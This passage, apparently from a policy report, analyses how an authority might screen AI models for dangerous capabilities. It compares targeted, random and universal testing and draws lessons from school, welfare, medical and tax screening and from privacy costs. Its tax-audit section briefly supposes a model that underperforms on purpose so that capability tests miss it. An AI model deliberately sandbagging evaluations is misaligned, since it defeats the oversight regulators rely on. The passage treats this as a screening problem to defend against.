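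Martonosi and Barnett doubt that the cases are independent, since investigators may recognise connections between members of a group. Versions of the same model have even more in common, so a filter would probably treat them alike. But if a developer found an unflagged version, pure targeting would have no chance of catching it. The random tenth would have a 9% chance, which may also deter some developers from trying.

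### When the filter and the test make the same mistakes

The figure of 14.4 targets found depends on the assumption that the filter and the test err independently. They may not, because the same feature of a model can cause both to err. If the filter is a benchmark ranking and the test is a capability evaluation, a model that runs out of tokens before answering will look weak in both.

Suppose the two targets that universal testing misses are among the four that the filter misses. Targeting then finds all 16 flagged targets instead of 14.4. But the authority would find only two of the four unflagged targets even if it tested every unflagged model. Testing a random tenth of the unflagged models would find 0.2 targets on average, and about four times in five it would find none.

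This overlap makes targeted screening look better than it is. An authority that used universal testing as the benchmark would calculate that targeted screening found 16 of 18 known targets (89%), when it actually found 16 of 20 (80%). If both of the test's misses are instead among the flagged targets, targeted screening finds only 14, but the test could detect all four targets that the filter missed.

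Correlation can have a much larger effect on false alarms. Universal testing wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless models. If errors are independent, about 4.9 of them are among the 98 harmless models that the filter picks out. If the same feature causes errors in both stages, all 49 could be among them. The authority would then have 16 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so 25% would be correct, slightly less than with universal testing.

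For example, an authority might select models for their high benchmark scores and estimate their training compute from the same scores. Both stages would wrongly flag an unusually efficient model. Checking the flagged models against cloud billing records would work better, because efficient training does not inflate the bill. Nobody appears to have measured how much such errors overlap for AI models, so an authority should prefer a second stage that uses different evidence from the first.

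### Where to set the cut-off

Most filters produce a score, and the authority has to choose the score above which it tests a system. The best choice depends on how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative, as it does when a developer decides whether to take precautions with a single model.

If M is again the cost of a miss and F is now the cost of an unnecessary test, lowering the cut-off is worthwhile as long as

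extra targets flagged × M > extra harmless models flagged × F

The next table applies this rule to four possible cut-offs for the invented filter, assuming for simplicity that the full test makes no mistakes.

| Cut-off | Targets flagged | Harmless models flagged | Best choice if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 20 | 2 to 13 times as much as an unnecessary test |
| Middle (as above) | 16 | 98 | 13 to 98 times as much |
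| Loose | 19 | 392 | 98 to 588 times as much |
| Test everyone | 20 | 980 | more than 588 times as much |

Moving from the middle to the loose cut-off, for example, catches 3 more targets but sends 294 more harmless models for testing. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 98 times as bad as an unnecessary test. Each cut-off is best over a wide range of ratios, so an authority can choose sensibly with a rough estimate of this ratio. The middle cut-off is best whether a miss is 30 or 60 times as bad.

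Testing a single model is again justified if the probability that it is a target is at least F ÷ (F + M), which is about 1% if a miss is 98 times as bad as an unnecessary test. Of the 297 models between the middle and loose cut-offs, 3 are targets, which is also about 1%, so at that ratio the authority has no reason to prefer one cut-off over the other.

The best cut-off also depends on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 models were targets and the filter still flagged the same proportions of targets and non-targets, moving from the middle to the loose cut-off would catch 30 more targets and add 240 unnecessary tests. That would be worthwhile if a miss were more than 8 times as bad as an unnecessary test. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, an article on forensic evidence, likewise says that the threshold that minimises the total harm from errors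 varies with the proportion of suspects who are guilty.

The article also discusses the saying that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. Under the formula, a court that follows this saying should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. An authority deciding whether to test an AI model can act on much weaker suspicion, because an unnecessary test does far less harm than a wrongful conviction.

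Minimising total cost may still be unfair to those wrongly flagged. According to the same article, the legal scholar E.K. Cheng argues that courts should also keep the probability of a false conviction acceptably low. An AI authority could similarly decide to test no more than 100 harmless models a year. With that limit, the middle cut-off would be the loosest it could use in the invented case, however much harm a miss might do.

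### Press's square-root rule

Press (2009) showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that an inspector who cannot remember whom she has already checked should check people in proportion to the square root of how suspicious they are. A developer 100 times as suspicious as another should be checked only 10 times as often. Checking in direct proportion to suspicion is inefficient for such an inspector.

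The result assumes that there is exactly one offender and that the inspector knows the true probability pᵢ that each person i is the offender. At each step she draws someone at random, choosing person i with probability qᵢ. If person i is the offender, it takes 1/qᵢ draws on average to find them. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives

average number of checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

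If she sets each qᵢ to pᵢ, every term is 1 and the total is N. If she ignores suspicion and sets each qᵢ to 1/N, the total is also N. Checking in proportion to suspicion is therefore no better than checking at random, because she keeps rechecking the same innocent people. The total is lowest when qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ.

Suppose one of 100 developers is hiding a model, and 10 of them are each 100 times as suspicious as any of the other 90.

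| Method | Average number of checks to find the offender |
|---|---|
| Keep a list and check the most suspicious first | 9.6 |
| No memory, in proportion to the square root of suspicion | 33 |
| Keep a list and check in random order | 50.5 |
| No memory, in proportion to suspicion | 100 |
| No memory, everyone equally likely | 100 |

The square-root rule takes a third as many checks as the other methods without memory, but more than three times as many as working down an ordered list. Press presents the ordered list as the best method for an authority that can use one. He proposed the square-root rule for cases where moral or practical reasons prevent the use of a list, such as airport checkpoints that keep no record of whom they have searched.

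An AI regulator that deals with a few dozen developers can easily keep a list, so the rule has little relevance to it. *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) compares 16 versions of the search problem. They find that an inspector with a list and a perfect test should check each case once, from most to least suspicious.

If the test sometimes misses a target, she may need to check the most suspicious cases again before she reaches the others. At each step, Hoogstrate and Klaassen would have her choose the case with the highest value of

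p × (1 − s)^m × s

where s is the test's sensitivity and m is the number of times she has already checked that case without finding anything. With a sensitivity of 0.90, each clean check reduces this value tenfold. In the example above, she should check each of the 10 most suspicious developers twice before turning to the other 90. After two clean checks, the developers are all equally suspicious. But this assumes that repeated tests err independently.

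The square-root rule also minimises the average time to find an offender, which is the wrong aim if the authority has only one chance. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, points out that airport security must stop an attacker before the flight, not on a later trip. In his example, staff can search 220 of 880 passengers. The attacker escapes 75% of the time if staff choose at random, 34% if they use the square-root rule and 15% if they search the most suspicious passengers. A regulator trying to find a dangerous model before its release is in a similar position, and should begin with the models most likely to be dangerous.

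Meng warns that attackers may exploit any method that does not treat everyone equally. His 15% figure also depends on accurate probabilities, which few regulators could estimate well.

The square-root rule might still help a cloud company that inspects individual computing jobs but, to protect privacy, keeps no record of which customers it has checked. The company would have to adjust for how many jobs each customer submits. Hoogstrate and Klaassen note that frequent flyers should have a lower chance of inspection on each trip. Likewise, if two customers are equally suspicious but one submits ten times as many jobs, the company should be a tenth as likely to inspect each of that customer's jobs.

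## What have schools, welfare programmes, clinics and tax authorities learned?

Most of the comparisons between strategies so far use invented figures, because no AI regulator appears to have published the results needed to calculate real ones. Schools looking for able pupils, welfare offices looking for poor households, clinics looking for early disease and tax authorities looking for false returns have faced the same choice for decades. Their experience only partly applies to AI, because most of the people whom schools, welfare offices and clinics look for want to be found, whereas an AI developer may prefer to stay hidden.

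### A Florida district tests every second-grader

Many American schools run gifted programmes, which offer special classes to pupils of high ability. About 3 million students take part, according to *How “gifted education” can be a game changer for disadvantaged boys* (Card, Chyn and Giuliano, 2025). Schools usually give the test that decides entry only to children referred by a teacher or parent, a form of targeted screening.

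In 2005, a large school district in Florida added a universal test. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, used the district's records to see which children referral had been missing. State law required an IQ of at least 130 for the gifted programme. The minimum was 116 for children who were still learning English or who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches because of low family income (called "disadvantaged" below).

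Under the new system, every second-grader took a classroom test of non-verbal reasoning that lasted less than an hour. Those who scored at least 130, or 115 if they were disadvantaged, could go on to a full IQ test with a psychologist. Parents and teachers could still refer children. The IQ thresholds stayed the same, so any increase in the number of pupils identified as gifted came from the wider screening.

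Card and Giuliano compared about 40,000 third-graders from the two years before the change had any effect with about 38,000 from the two years after.

| Pupils | Took an IQ test, before | Took an IQ test, after | Placed in programme, before | Placed in programme, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16% | 24% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Disadvantaged | 13% | 24% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Others | 18% | 23% | 5.1% | 6.6% |

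Some of this growth would have happened anyway. After adjusting for the existing trend, Card and Giuliano attribute 1.5 percentage points of the overall increase to screening. The figure is 2.5 points for disadvantaged pupils and 0.6 for the others, though the 0.6 could be due to chance.

Without the universal test, about 1.8% of disadvantaged pupils would have entered the programme instead of 4.3%, so referral alone would have found roughly 42% of those whom the two methods found together. For other pupils, the share would have been about 91%. Both percentages overstate the sensitivity of referral, because the combined system must have missed some able children too.

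Of the newly found children, about 79% were disadvantaged, 46% were Hispanic and 29% had parents who mainly spoke English. Among the children whom referral would have found anyway, 16% were Hispanic and 74% had parents who mainly spoke English. The disadvantaged pupils in both groups had the same average IQ, about 124, but the newly found ones did less well in ordinary school tests. A fifth of these newly found pupils had an IQ of 130 or more. Card and Giuliano suggest that parents and teachers often fail to recognise ability in poor, immigrant and minority children whose schoolwork is unremarkable.

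Of the four fields, schools offer the closest parallel to finding AI models that nobody has thought to check. Epoch AI's search for models above 10^25 FLOP concentrated on seven companies known to have enough hardware, much as teachers look hardest at pupils with good marks. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the Florida figures show that such a search can work very well for the expected candidates and badly for the rest, and that the searchers may not notice.

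### What happened when the money ran out

The classroom test was cheap, but the follow-up IQ tests were expensive. The share of pupils given an IQ test rose by 8 percentage points, or about 1,500 extra tests a year, between three and four for each extra child placed. The district cut its funding for IQ tests in 2007, during the recession, and suspended the universal test in 2010 or 2011 (Card and Giuliano give both dates). By 2011, the share of third-graders in the programme had fallen back to its 2004–2005 level.

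The decline strengthens the case that screening caused the earlier increase. Parents and teachers might have referred more children because the new test had drawn attention to the programme, but they probably would not have forgotten about the programme as soon as the test stopped. A regulator would repeat the district's mistake if it required every developer to declare its models without the budget to examine the declarations.

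The evidence comes from a single district, which did not assign the test at random. Card and Giuliano acknowledge that the district's non-verbal test and its lower threshold for disadvantaged pupils may both have contributed to the result. To check whether the number of gifted pupils normally fluctuates this much, they looked at 22 other large Florida districts. The average change there over the same years was close to zero, and the district's increase was more than two and a half standard deviations above that average.

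The final decision also still involved discretion, as it took account of parents' and teachers' views and a checklist of "gifted indicators". After the reform, 6.4% of disadvantaged pupils had a qualifying IQ but only 4.3% entered the programme, compared with 7.7% and 6.6% of other pupils. Part of the gap may have other causes, but screening everyone at the first stage cannot stop later discretionary decisions from excluding qualified candidates.

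### Two hurdles in a row

*What You Don't Look For, You Won't Find*, psychologist Matthew McBee's 2016 commentary on an earlier version of the study, attributes the result to nominations. A pupil who must be nominated before taking the test can be missed at either step, and the test cannot identify pupils who were never nominated to take it.

The loss can be large. Suppose a school wants to find the most able tenth of its pupils and has an excellent test, with 95% of the variation in scores reflecting real differences in ability. Even if every pupil takes it, the test will find only 84% of that tenth, because small errors push some of them below the cut-off. Now suppose that teachers first choose which pupils take the test, and that their judgement has a correlation of 0.7 with the test scores, which is good for a judgement of this kind. If scores follow a bell curve, the share found depends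 on how many pupils the teachers nominate.

| Pupils nominated for the test | Share of the most able tenth found |
|---|---|
| All | 84% |
| Top 50% | 81% |
| Top 35% | 75% |
| Top 20% | 61% |
| Top 10% | 43% |
| Top 5% | 27% |

If teachers nominate only as many pupils as the school wants, the school will miss about half of those it could have found. If they nominate everyone they consider above average, the school halves the number of tests and misses very few of these pupils. The Florida district set the cut-off for its classroom test almost exactly at the final IQ threshold, so it probably still missed many able children whom no one referred.

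The lesson for AI is that a first filter should be much looser than the final criterion. Suppose training compute had a correlation of 0.7 with a dangerous capability, and a regulator wanted to find the most capable tenth of models. A compute threshold that only a tenth of models exceeded would miss more than half of those the regulator wanted. Nobody knows the real correlation, and this estimate assumes a bell curve, which models may not follow. But it is clear that such a strict filter would miss capable models, which favours the low compute threshold with light duties that Heim and Koessler recommend over a high threshold that triggers every duty at once.

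Testing everyone does not correct faults in the test itself. *The (Conference) Room Where it Happens* (Dixson, Peters and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 25,000 second-graders in another large district, which already gives all of them ability tests. Pupils from low-income families made up about 30% of the group but only 10% of those the district judged eligible for advanced classes. Differences in test scores accounted for most of the gap. Among pupils with similar scores and teacher ratings, the odds of selection were over five times as high for Black pupils as for Asian American pupils.

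Dixson and colleagues conclude that the main problem is unequal opportunities to learn before the test, while critics consider the tests themselves biased. Comparing pupils with similar scores cannot settle the dispute, because any bias in the scores would also affect the comparison.

### How a proxy misjudges the poor

Welfare offices in poor countries often cannot check incomes because few people have payslips or file tax returns. Many governments therefore use a proxy means test, which Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) describe as a score based on a few easily observed characteristics, such as household size and the gender of the household head. Statisticians use a survey of some households' consumption to weight each characteristic by how strongly it predicts consumption. Officials then use those weights to score everyone else and pay the households with the lowest scores.

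Economists call a poor household that gets nothing an exclusion error, or false negative, and a better-off household that gets paid an inclusion error, or false positive. Suppose a programme wants to reach the poorest fifth of households and pays the fifth with the lowest scores. If the score explains half of the variation in consumption, and both scores and consumption follow a bell curve, the programme will reach 57% of the poorest fifth, and 43% of the households it pays will be better off.

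| Household's true position | Chance that the programme pays it |
|---|---|
| 1st percentile (poorest) | 87% |
| 5th percentile | 68% |
| 10th percentile | 54% |
| 20th percentile (the line) | 36% |
| 30th percentile | 25% |
| 50th percentile | 12% |
| 80th percentile | 2% |

The proxy separates the very poor from the comfortable fairly well, but can barely tell a household just below the line from one just above it. A household exactly on the line has only a 36% chance of being scored as poor, rather than 50%, because the scoring pulls every estimate towards the average. If a family is poor for reasons that its size and roof do not show, such as illness or debt, the score will rate it as better off than it is.

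*A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) used data from nine African countries to test several methods of identifying poor households by predicting their consumption. The standard method helped to filter out households that were not poor, but it excluded many that were. Even with a budget that could have ended poverty if officials had known everyone's true consumption, no method reduced the poverty rate by more than about a quarter. Methods that focused on predicting consumption among the poor, instead of across the whole population, generally did better.

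That last result could help an AI regulator. A formula that predicts capability well for the average model may predict it poorly near the threshold, where the decisions are difficult, so its designers should fit and test it on models near the threshold. More precise measurement would not help much, because the mistakes are proxy errors.

Universal schemes exclude fewer people than targeted ones. A report on the Church of Sweden's website gives exclusion errors below 10% for four universal schemes, and below 2% for Georgia's old-age pension and Mongolia's child benefit. Errors were higher for South Africa's grants, which use a simple means test to keep out the better-off. Universal schemes still miss some people because they never register.

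The objection to universal schemes is that they spread the money thinly. Using data from Indonesia and Peru, Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken concluded in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (2018) that targeted payments may do considerably more good, despite errors in who receives them, because the same budget allows much larger payments to the poor.

Consider an invented programme with $100,000 for 1,000 households. A universal scheme would pay each household $100. A targeted scheme would pay $500 to each of 200 households, including 114 of the 200 poorest. The 200 poorest would get $285 on average instead of $100, but 86 of them would get nothing. Hanna and Olken count this as a real drawback of targeting, because it treats households in the same position differently.

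An authority that examines AI models also has to divide a fixed budget, but spreading it thinly is worse for testing than for welfare payments. A poor family can still use $100, whereas an evaluation given a fifth of the time it needs may find nothing, and the developer could present that result as evidence that the model is safe. The case for concentrating on fewer models is therefore stronger than the case for concentrating on fewer families in welfare, at least for expensive tests.

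### When paperwork does the selecting

Many programmes require people to apply, and the application form unintentionally screens some of them out. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo tested this in *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), an experiment with about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over the next nine months, 6% of the people they did not contact enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter saying that they probably qualified and 18% of those who also got help with the application.

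Paperwork could in theory improve targeting if only people in real need took the trouble, but the evidence is mixed. The extra people who enrolled in Pennsylvania were somewhat less needy than those who usually do. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, 2019) found the opposite pattern when Social Security offices, which helped Americans claim disability benefits, closed. The number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16% and applications by only 10%, so the closures disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified. The effect was largest for applicants with little education.

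AI developers fill in forms to meet a duty rather than to claim a benefit, so a difficult form makes declaring harder and gives evasive developers an excuse not to do it. The Pennsylvania result suggests that a regulator could cheaply reach honest developers that have overlooked a rule by writing to companies that might be above the threshold and helping them with the calculation. But more than four out of five people who were offered such help in the experiment still did not enroll, so this outreach alone will not get every developer to declare.

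### What doctors ask before they screen

Medicine has the oldest explicit rules for deciding whether to screen. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), which James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization, proposed ten criteria. For example, the condition should be an important problem, with an early stage doctors can recognise and a course they understand. The test should be suitable and acceptable to the public. Doctors should agree on whom to treat, the cost should be reasonable relative to total medical spending, and screening should be ongoing rather than done once.

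The criteria that matter most here are that there should be an accepted treatment for people with the disease, and facilities to diagnose and treat them. Without these, a positive result brings worry and expense but no benefit.

A British trial of about 200,000 women tested regular screening for ovarian cancer (Menon et al., 2021). One method, which combined blood tests with ultrasound, found 39% more early-stage cancers than doctors found in unscreened women, but it did not reduce deaths from the disease. The researchers would have judged the programme a success if they had measured only early detection.

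The follow-up can also be hard to judge, because early test results can miss its main benefit. *Does Gifted Education Work?* (Card and Giuliano, 2014) found no gains in reading or mathematics among children in the Florida school district who entered gifted classes by narrowly passing an IQ threshold, though pupils admitted for past achievement did gain. *Can Gifted Education Help Higher-Ability Boys from Disadvantaged Backgrounds?* (Card, Chyn and Giuliano, 2024) later found that gifted status raised college entry by around 50% among disadvantaged boys who only just qualified. It had little effect on college entry for girls and none on standardized test scores.

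AI screening meets some of the Wilson–Jungner criteria better than others. Dangerous capabilities are an important problem, and developers can add safeguards or withhold a model. But experts disagree about which models need which safeguards, and nobody appears to have measured whether flagging models under a threshold rule reduces harm. A regulator could start collecting that evidence by recording what each flag led to, such as a delayed release or a stronger safeguard, as well as the number of models flagged.

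In England's mature breast screening programme, about 4 in 100 women screened have to return for more tests, and 1 of those 4 turns out to have cancer, according to the National Health Service. So three-quarters of the recalls are false positives, close to the 73% in the invented AI case. Doctors accept this because the next step is usually another scan or a small tissue sample.

False positives accumulate when screening is repeated. The programme invites women every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday, or about seven times. If each round carried an independent 3% risk of a false positive, 19% of women would have at least one over seven rounds. A developer that submits every new version of a model for testing should expect false positives to accumulate in a similar way.

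Breast screening also produces overdiagnosis, in which doctors correctly diagnose a cancer that would never have caused harm. An independent panel led by Michael Marmot estimated in 2012 that inviting 10,000 women to be screened for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent 43 deaths and overdiagnose 129 cancers. Those 129 diagnoses are the medical equivalent of proxy errors because the cancers are real. A better scanner would not reduce their number and might increase it.

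### How random audits keep a targeted system honest

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most returns to audit by looking for signs of error, but it also audits a random sample. Its current random audit programme, the National Research Program, began with about 45,000 individual returns for 2001. From 2006 the IRS ran a smaller study every year, at first with around 14,000 returns out of roughly 140 million.

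The random audits show how often each kind of return is wrong, including the kinds that ordinary audits leave out. Statisticians use the results to build a formula that scores every return by how likely an audit is to change it, and examiners then look among the high-scoring returns for ones to audit. Ordinary audits could not provide this data because they mainly cover returns that the previous formula marked as suspicious.

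The last random audits before the 2001 study covered returns for 1988, so the system went without fresh data for over a decade. The IRS cancelled a later round in 1995 after complaints about the burden on honest taxpayers, who had to justify their returns at length although nothing suggested they had done anything wrong. Tax habits changed in the meantime, but probably more slowly than AI training methods do.

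An AI regulator can also use a random sample to set its filter's weights, but with much less precision. If 2% of tax returns had a particular fault, a sample of 14,000 would include about 280 of them, enough to see what they have in common. The random tenth in the invented AI case contains only 0.4 missed targets on average, which is far too few to set the weights.

Random audits also miss whatever auditors cannot detect. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (John Guyton, Patrick Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) compared random audits with other evidence, such as data on offshore bank accounts, and found that the audits rarely detected evasion through foreign accounts and complicated private businesses, both of which are concentrated among the very rich. A formula for selecting whom to audit, if built on those results, would underestimate evasion by the very rich. Similarly,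 if a capability test cannot detect a model that underperforms on purpose, applying the test to a random sample of models will not show that such models exist.

### Unequal audits without the use of race

The IRS neither records taxpayers' race nor uses it to choose audits. Even so, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The study used 2014 returns and estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. The result is a range because those probabilities are uncertain.

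Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low incomes, where Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants. The researchers used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit, and found that the gap depended on the aim of the selection. If the IRS had looked for the largest amounts of unpaid tax, it would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate. The gap tended to appear when the aim was to avoid audits that find nothing, or to recover wrongly paid credits instead of unpaid tax in general.

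Suppose 60% of one type of tax return contain an error worth $1,000, usually about which parent may claim a child, and the IRS can check each return by post for $100. Suppose also that 40% of returns with small-business income contain an error worth $5,000, but auditing each one costs $600.

| Type of return | Chance of an error | Expected recovery | Cost of audit | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
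| Doubtful claim for a child | 60% | $600 | $100 | $500 |
| Small-business income | 40% | $2,000 | $600 | $1,400 |

A tax agency that wants as few fruitless audits as possible will choose the returns most likely to contain an error, while one that wants the most money from each audit will choose those with the largest expected underpayment. If Black claimants file more of the first type and fewer of the second, the first aim will produce a racial gap in audits even if no one uses race to select returns.

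The agency had reasons for its approach. Audits by post are cheap and need few specialist staff. In the invented case, the first type brings in more per dollar spent, $6 compared with $3.33. Congress has also pressed the IRS for years to reduce mistaken credit payments. But acting on these reasons is a choice about priorities, and a selection formula can make that choice look like a neutral finding about who is suspicious.

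In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the Senate that the agency's initial research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face higher audit rates. Later that year, the IRS said it would substantially reduce postal audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits, and that it was changing how it selected them. Outsiders could not easily have proved the problem, or tested remedies, without access to the random audits.

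AI regulators could make the same mistake if they measure their success by the share of inspections that find a violation. Missing documents at a small company are easy to find and prove. A leading developer's disputed compute total takes months to resolve and may turn out to be correct, but an error in it could matter far more.

### People who do not want to be found

Of the four fields, tax is the closest to AI in its incentives. A gifted child does not try to fail the test, and a poor household will usually answer the door. Referral and application forms miss people mostly because those people do not know that they qualify or give up on the process. A universal check can correct much of that, which is one reason it worked so well in Florida. It would do less against developers who deliberately underreport or make their models underperform on the test.

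Appeals can correct some false negatives in welfare programmes, because a wrongly excluded household has a reason to complain. The developer of an AI model that screening missed has no such reason, and the people the model might harm usually do not know it exists.

The random audits suggest that reports from third parties help most against people who would rather not declare their income. The IRS estimates that Americans fail to report only about 1% of their wages, which employers report to the agency and withhold tax from. For income that no one else reports, such as much of what sole traders earn, the figure is about 55%. The taxpayers in the two groups may differ in other ways, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

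For AI, the nearest equivalent to an employer's report is a cloud company's record of the chips a customer rented. The comparison supports requiring such records rather than relying on developers' own totals. It is imperfect because a cloud company may lose a valuable customer by reporting its usage, while an employer usually gains nothing by hiding a worker's wages. A developer that owns its chips is also like a sole trader, with no third party to report on it.

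## What do the strategies cost in privacy and fairness?

Screening collects information about developers and cloud customers who are below the threshold. For example, if cloud companies had to report how many chips each customer used, the reports could expose a developer that understates its compute, but they would also create a record of every honest customer they cover. Compliance is also harder for small companies, because paperwork that a large company gives to its lawyers may take a small company weeks.

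### What each method reveals

| Method | What it reveals | Who sees it | What could leak | Safeguards proposed or in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Compute totals, sometimes plans for future training | The regulator or the public | Product plans and methods | Trade-secret protection |
| KYC check | Identity, owners, purpose | The cloud company; the government in high-risk cases | Personal data | A high threshold; encrypted comparison of customer lists |
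| Workload monitoring | When and how heavily a customer uses its chips | The cloud company; the regulator on request | The timing and size of a training run | Use of billing data only; anonymous totals |
| Inspection | Hardware, training records, staff accounts | Inspectors or auditors | Trade secrets and security weaknesses | On-site viewing, confidentiality agreements, redacted reports |
| Model testing | An unreleased model, sometimes its parameters | Testers | The model itself | Testing on the developer's own servers |

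Declarations reveal the least about individuals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers privacy "overwhelmingly not an issue" for the disclosures it discusses, except those covering a company's internal training data or detailed records of how people use a model. It adds that developers lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and that they can share more sensitive facts with a government that has good information security. This security matters for notices sent before training starts, because a leak could reveal a product months before its release.

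KYC checks collect more personal information. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies record each owner's and key manager's aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identification number. They expect customers to have most of this ready because banks already ask for it. That makes the check easier, but it still creates another copy that someone could steal.

Workload monitoring can be less intrusive if it relies on what cloud companies already record for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests giving regulators general usage data on request, while the cloud company keeps the details confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them. Spot checks might be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring only for the riskiest. The paper also proposes anonymous totals for studying trends, but these protect privacy poorly when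 they cover few customers. If a regulator published the combined usage of two customers, each could subtract its own and learn the other's. Google, Microsoft and Amazon both rent out chips and develop AI models, so the company monitoring a developer may be its competitor.

Inspectors and auditors need access to more sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and examine training processes, records of management decisions and the division of computing power between projects. To limit leaks, only a few members of the audit team could view the most sensitive documents, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share, and the public would receive a redacted report. But these protections make it harder for outsiders to check whether the auditors left out something important.

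Model testing carries the most serious risk of theft, because a developer cannot retrieve a stolen copy of its model. Testing through the developer's servers reduces this risk because testers never hold the parameters. However, they may then be unable to fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, which makes false negatives more likely.

### Why the number of innocent parties matters

The total loss of privacy from a screening method depends on how many harmless parties it affects and how much it intrudes on each. In the invented population of 1,000 models, 980 are harmless. The next table shows how many of those 980 undergo the full test under each strategy.

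| Strategy | Harmless models tested | Targets found | Harmless models tested per target found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 980 | 18 | 54 |
| Random, 114 tests | 112 | 2.1 | 54 |
| Targeted | 98 | 14.4 | 7 |
| Targeted, plus a random tenth of the rest | 186 | 14.8 | 13 |

Random screening tests fewer harmless models than universal screening, but just as many for each target it finds. Targeted screening does far better on this measure. However, the filter covers all 1,000 models, so

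total privacy cost = all harmless models × cost of the filter + harmless models flagged × cost of the test

If the filter uses a public benchmark ranking, the first term is close to zero. If it uses cloud bills, all 980 harmless developers lose some privacy, including the 882 whose models the authority never tests. A public filter may therefore be better even if it is slightly less accurate.

The number of cloud customers affected depends mostly on whether the rule has a compute threshold. Egan and Heim propose one and expect their rule to cover "only a small number of customers" of a few US cloud companies, but they give no count. The closest official figure comes from a separate US proposal of September 2024, which would have required companies to report very large clusters and models above 10^26 operations. The government estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded those thresholds. Those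 companies are developers and cluster owners, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the number of cloud customers.

In contrast, the KYC rule that the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed in January 2024 set no minimum amount of compute for identity checks. Every foreign customer of a US cloud company would have had to provide a name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, even for a free trial. The company would also have recorded the IP address and time of each visit to the account. American customers would have been exempt, but companies would still have had to verify that they were American. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed.

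The number of customers checked matters more than the accuracy of the check. A check that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless customers would probably flag none out of 15, but about 10,000 out of a million.

### What money-laundering checks produce

Banks have decades of experience with KYC checks on very large numbers of customers. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for its report *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of the reports.

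If that 4% applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 would have led to a known follow-up. The other 624 were not all false alarms, because several alerts can concern the same crime and investigators may use a report without telling the bank. The institute also wanted lighter rules, so it had an interest in showing that the reports achieved little. Even so, the banks dismissed most alerts, and for each one an employee or a computer had examined a customer's transactions.

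Banks bear most of the cost, rather than the government. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US compliance with financial-crime rules cost $40.7 billion in 2022. The estimate is from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and may benefit from a high number. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the agency that receives the reports. If the estimate is roughly right, private companies spend more than 150 times as much as the agency, so a government that looks only at its own budget could easily underestimate the cost of a KYC scheme.

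Costly checks can also harm customers whom nobody suspects. Some banks have closed the accounts of whole groups, such as charities that work in war zones, because investigating them cost more than their business was worth. A cloud company might turn away small foreign research groups for the same reason. This is less likely under a scheme with a high threshold, because anyone who spends millions of dollars on chips is worth the cost of a check.

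### Who bears the compliance costs

The Department of Commerce estimated that 897 companies would need an average of about 274 hours each to set up the identity checks in its proposal. Updating and certifying the system would then take about 91 hours a year. Companies that sell cloud services through foreign resellers would need 184 more hours.

For a company with ten employees, 274 hours is about 1.5% of a year's work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that an average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on all regulation. Setting up this one system could therefore take about as large a share of a small cloud company's labour as all regulation takes at an average firm in a year. For a very large company, the share would be tiny. The proposal lets companies adapt their systems to their size, which should reduce this difference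 but would not eliminate it.

The department's estimate of its own costs also appears to contain an error. It expected to spend $409,200 reviewing 500 notifications, with two staff members each working ten hours per notification at $102.30 an hour. Those inputs give about $1.02 million.

Official estimates for other laws show the same disadvantage for small firms. California's impact assessment for its 2018 consumer privacy law estimated the initial cost to all companies at about $55 billion. It assumed $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That is $5,000 per employee in a firm of ten and $400 per employee in a firm of 5,000.

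A study supporting the 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The estimate covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models later, so the assessment does not show what the 10^25 FLOP threshold costs developers.

Most academic developers are exempt from screening because they stay below the compute thresholds. They would lose that exemption if a regulator lowered the thresholds or tested every model regardless of compute.

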